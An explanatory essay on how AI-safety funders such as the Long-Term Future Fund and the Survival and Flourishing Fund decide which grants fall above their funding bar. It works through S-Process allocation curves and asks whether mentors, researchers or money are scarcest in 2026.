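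Even this assumes that the cost per researcher is known. If each researcher costs $187,500, the most pessimistic of the earlier estimates, Holton's method gives 12 QARYs per $1 million instead of 75. But if the camp's alumni work on topics that CAIS considers ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, the result rises to 120. A funder can use these figures to find out which facts, such as what the alumni now work on, would change the choice between the camp and the stipends, but not to make that choice.

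### The next grant on the list

Few funders use models like these to choose between grants. They usually rank the applications and see how far down the list their money will go. In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund illustrated this for donors. It ranked six months of applications by the managers' average scores, calculated how many it could fund at different budgets, and created fictional examples by blending randomly chosen grants from each level.

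| Money for six months | An example of what the fund could add at this level |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD graduate to study how current AI models fail |
| $1 million | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety |
| $5 million | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher |
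| $7.5 million | $85,000 for a PhD graduate to try a theoretical topic, after an earlier grant led to no substantial results |
| $10 million | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't think was especially important |

The fund's bar of 2.9 was between the $1 million and $5 million levels. Its earlier bars of 2.5 and 2.0 matched the $5 million and $7.5 million levels. A typical applicant near the bar was a recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to do independent research. They had shown some interest in the field and above-average competence, but nothing exceptional, and their mentor was more enthusiastic about the project than the fund was. The managers thought the median application of this kind would score a little below 2.5, so whether such an applicant got a grant could depend on how much donors had given that month.

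The managers mostly wanted to decide whether to fund each application, so their scores were imprecise for applications far from the funding bar. The list therefore shows roughly which projects one more dollar would have paid for, but not how much less good a dollar would have done at the $7.5 million level than at the $1 million level.

Open Philanthropy was adding $2 for every $1 that other people gave to the fund. A donor who thought those $2 would otherwise do no good could count all $3 as their own effect. One who thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise spend the money equally well elsewhere should have counted only $1. The fund therefore told donors to give to another organisation if they thought it was better by some multiple between one and three, with the exact multiple depending on how they saw the match.

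The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* later gave more fictionalised examples of grants the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, including six months of independent research on detecting deception. The fund also listed some of the most promising applications it had turned down, including one for about $25,000 to continue research on a language model that plays chess. Lists like these are more useful to a donor than lists of a fund's greatest successes, because those projects would probably have got their money anyway.

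### How the S-Process sets a margin

In the S-Process, evaluators state in advance how the value of additional money falls as a grant gets bigger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the basic method. Each evaluator, called a Recommender, draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Recommenders adjust their curves as they discuss the applicants. Jaan Tallinn, the funder, draws similar curves for how much money he wants each Recommender to direct, and he can change the final amounts.

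In an earlier round that gave away $9.6 million, Recommenders described each curve by the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent between the two. The software then gave each Recommender $1,000 at a time to spend on whichever option had the highest value on their curves, including holding the money for a future round.

In a hypothetical case, one Recommender has $320,000 to divide between two applicants. The first dollar to a lie-detection project is worth 10 units, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. The first dollar to a theory project is worth 6 units, and the value falls in the same way to zero at $600,000. The software gives the first $80,000 to lie detection. The next dollar to either project is then worth 6 units, so the software begins to split the money. It finishes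 with $120,000 for lie detection and $200,000 for theory, when one more dollar to either project is worth 4 units. This Recommender's funding bar is therefore 4 units, although the average dollar was worth 5.75.

Applicants can exploit the curves by asking for more money. If the lie-detection team persuades the Recommender that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, its curve falls half as fast, and its grant rises from $120,000 to about $206,000. The team gains $86,000 at the theorists' expense without improving its project. A Recommender in the $9.6 million round thought this was a real problem and advised applicants to request large sums.

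The same person said that any one Recommender who controlled the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. With so much money available, the process became closer to pass or fail, and the ranking of the good applicants mattered little. An extra dollar in such a round is worth only as much as a dollar saved for later.

One enthusiastic Recommender can fund a project without general approval. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received recommendations of $1,561,000 from the three Recommenders in the Freedom Track (which focuses on preventing concentrations of power), $46,000 from the six in the Main Track, and nothing from the three in the Fairness Track. The recommendations for MATS ($289,000) all came from the Main Track, and those for AI Safety Camp ($200,000) all came from the Freedom Track. These differences are consistent with the wide disagreements between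 raters in Sempere's experiments, though they don't measure disagreement exactly, since a Recommender may see less need to fund a group that others are already supporting.

The 2025 round also included a simulated Recommender that used the average of everyone's curves. It directed $3.58 million, including $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI. Averaging favours applicants that many people think are fairly good, while the rest of the process can fund applicants that a single person thinks are excellent. There is a case for having both in a heavy-tailed field.

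The bar for funding also depends on the total amount available. The fund had expected to give $10 million to $20 million in 2025, but recommended $34.33 million. The three Freedom Track Recommenders were expected to direct $2 million to $4 million, but directed $13.99 million. The fund also publishes recommendations beyond the amount Tallinn provided, so other donors can see which projects fell just below the bar.

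Funders' bars are hard to compare. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2.9 was a score, the S-Process uses each Recommender's own units, and neither converts into QARYs or a lower chance of catastrophe. Coefficient Giving gives only a ratio, saying that the grants it offers to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal grants. If that is right, the bar depends on whether the money comes from Coefficient Giving or from an outside donor.

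### What is scarcest in 2026?

Safety research needs money, researchers and mentors, and more of one is little use without the others. Suppose each project requires one new researcher, $150,000 and a tenth of a mentor's time, and the field has 2,000 new researchers, $180 million and 80 mentors. The money would pay for 1,200 projects, but the mentors could supervise only 800. Another researcher or another $150,000 would therefore add no projects, while each additional mentor would add ten until there were 120 mentors, when money would become the limit.

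Experienced people seem to be scarcer than newcomers. Many people are finishing research programmes in 2026, Kidd describes how hard it is to find good mentors, and some jobs stay open despite hundreds of applications. But most of this evidence comes from people who run programmes or recruit for organisations, and they see the shortages that affect their own work.

Money is less scarce overall than it was, but it doesn't reach everyone. Coefficient Giving turned down some applicants because it had too few grantmakers, and a larger budget wouldn't have helped them. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund once said that the fund needed strong applications, good grantmakers and money all at once, and that it was hard to recruit someone to lead it without a good chance of enough money to make the job worthwhile.

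One response is to have experienced people spend more time developing others. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues that helping several people into the field can multiply one person's impact, and that past work of this kind had large and predictable effects. The grantmaker bases this on surveys by the funder's own team and on conversations with people who now work on AI risk. A comment on the piece discusses its suggestion that some people in technical and policy jobs might do more good this way. That depends on how well the next-best person would do their current job. If a senior researcher leaves a team that nobody else can lead, the field loses all of their research and supervision there.

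Training can also worsen the shortage before easing it. Suppose each newcomer takes a tenth of a mentor's time for two years, and one in twenty later becomes a full-time mentor. Producing one new mentor then takes four years of full-time mentoring, and the new mentor needs another four years to replace that time. If dangerous AI systems arrive less than six years after the newcomers start, the training will have used more mentoring than it produced.
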